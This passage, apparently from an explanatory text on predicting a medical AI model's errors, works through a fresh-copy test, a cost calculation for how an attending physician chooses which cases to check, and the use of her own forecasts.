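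An improvement at the fourth step would show that the pair's own history contains something the pool lacks. The researchers could find out what it is by sending the failed prompts to a fresh copy of the same assistant with no stored notes. If the fresh copy gets them right, the notes or earlier conversations probably caused the errors. If it fails too, the more likely cause is an unusual caseload, and checked cases from similar physicians could replace her own.

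Better predictions matter only if they change what somebody does. Suppose the attending oversees 1,000 cases, 40 of which are failures, and each check takes her 15 minutes while each missed error loses her 300. If the predictor gives every case the same 4% risk, she checks none of them, because a check would save only 12 minutes on average, and she loses 12,000 minutes. If the added history lets the predictor identify 200 cases that contain 30 of the failures, she spends 3,000 minutes checking those cases and loses another 3,000 to the ten failures she misses, which halves her total loss to 6,000 minutes.

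The researchers could also use the physician's own judgment as a source of information. Before each outcome was known, she would write down how likely she thought the assistant was to be wrong. If her forecasts did better than all four steps, she would have noticed something that none of the records contained, and the researchers could ask her what it was and start recording it.
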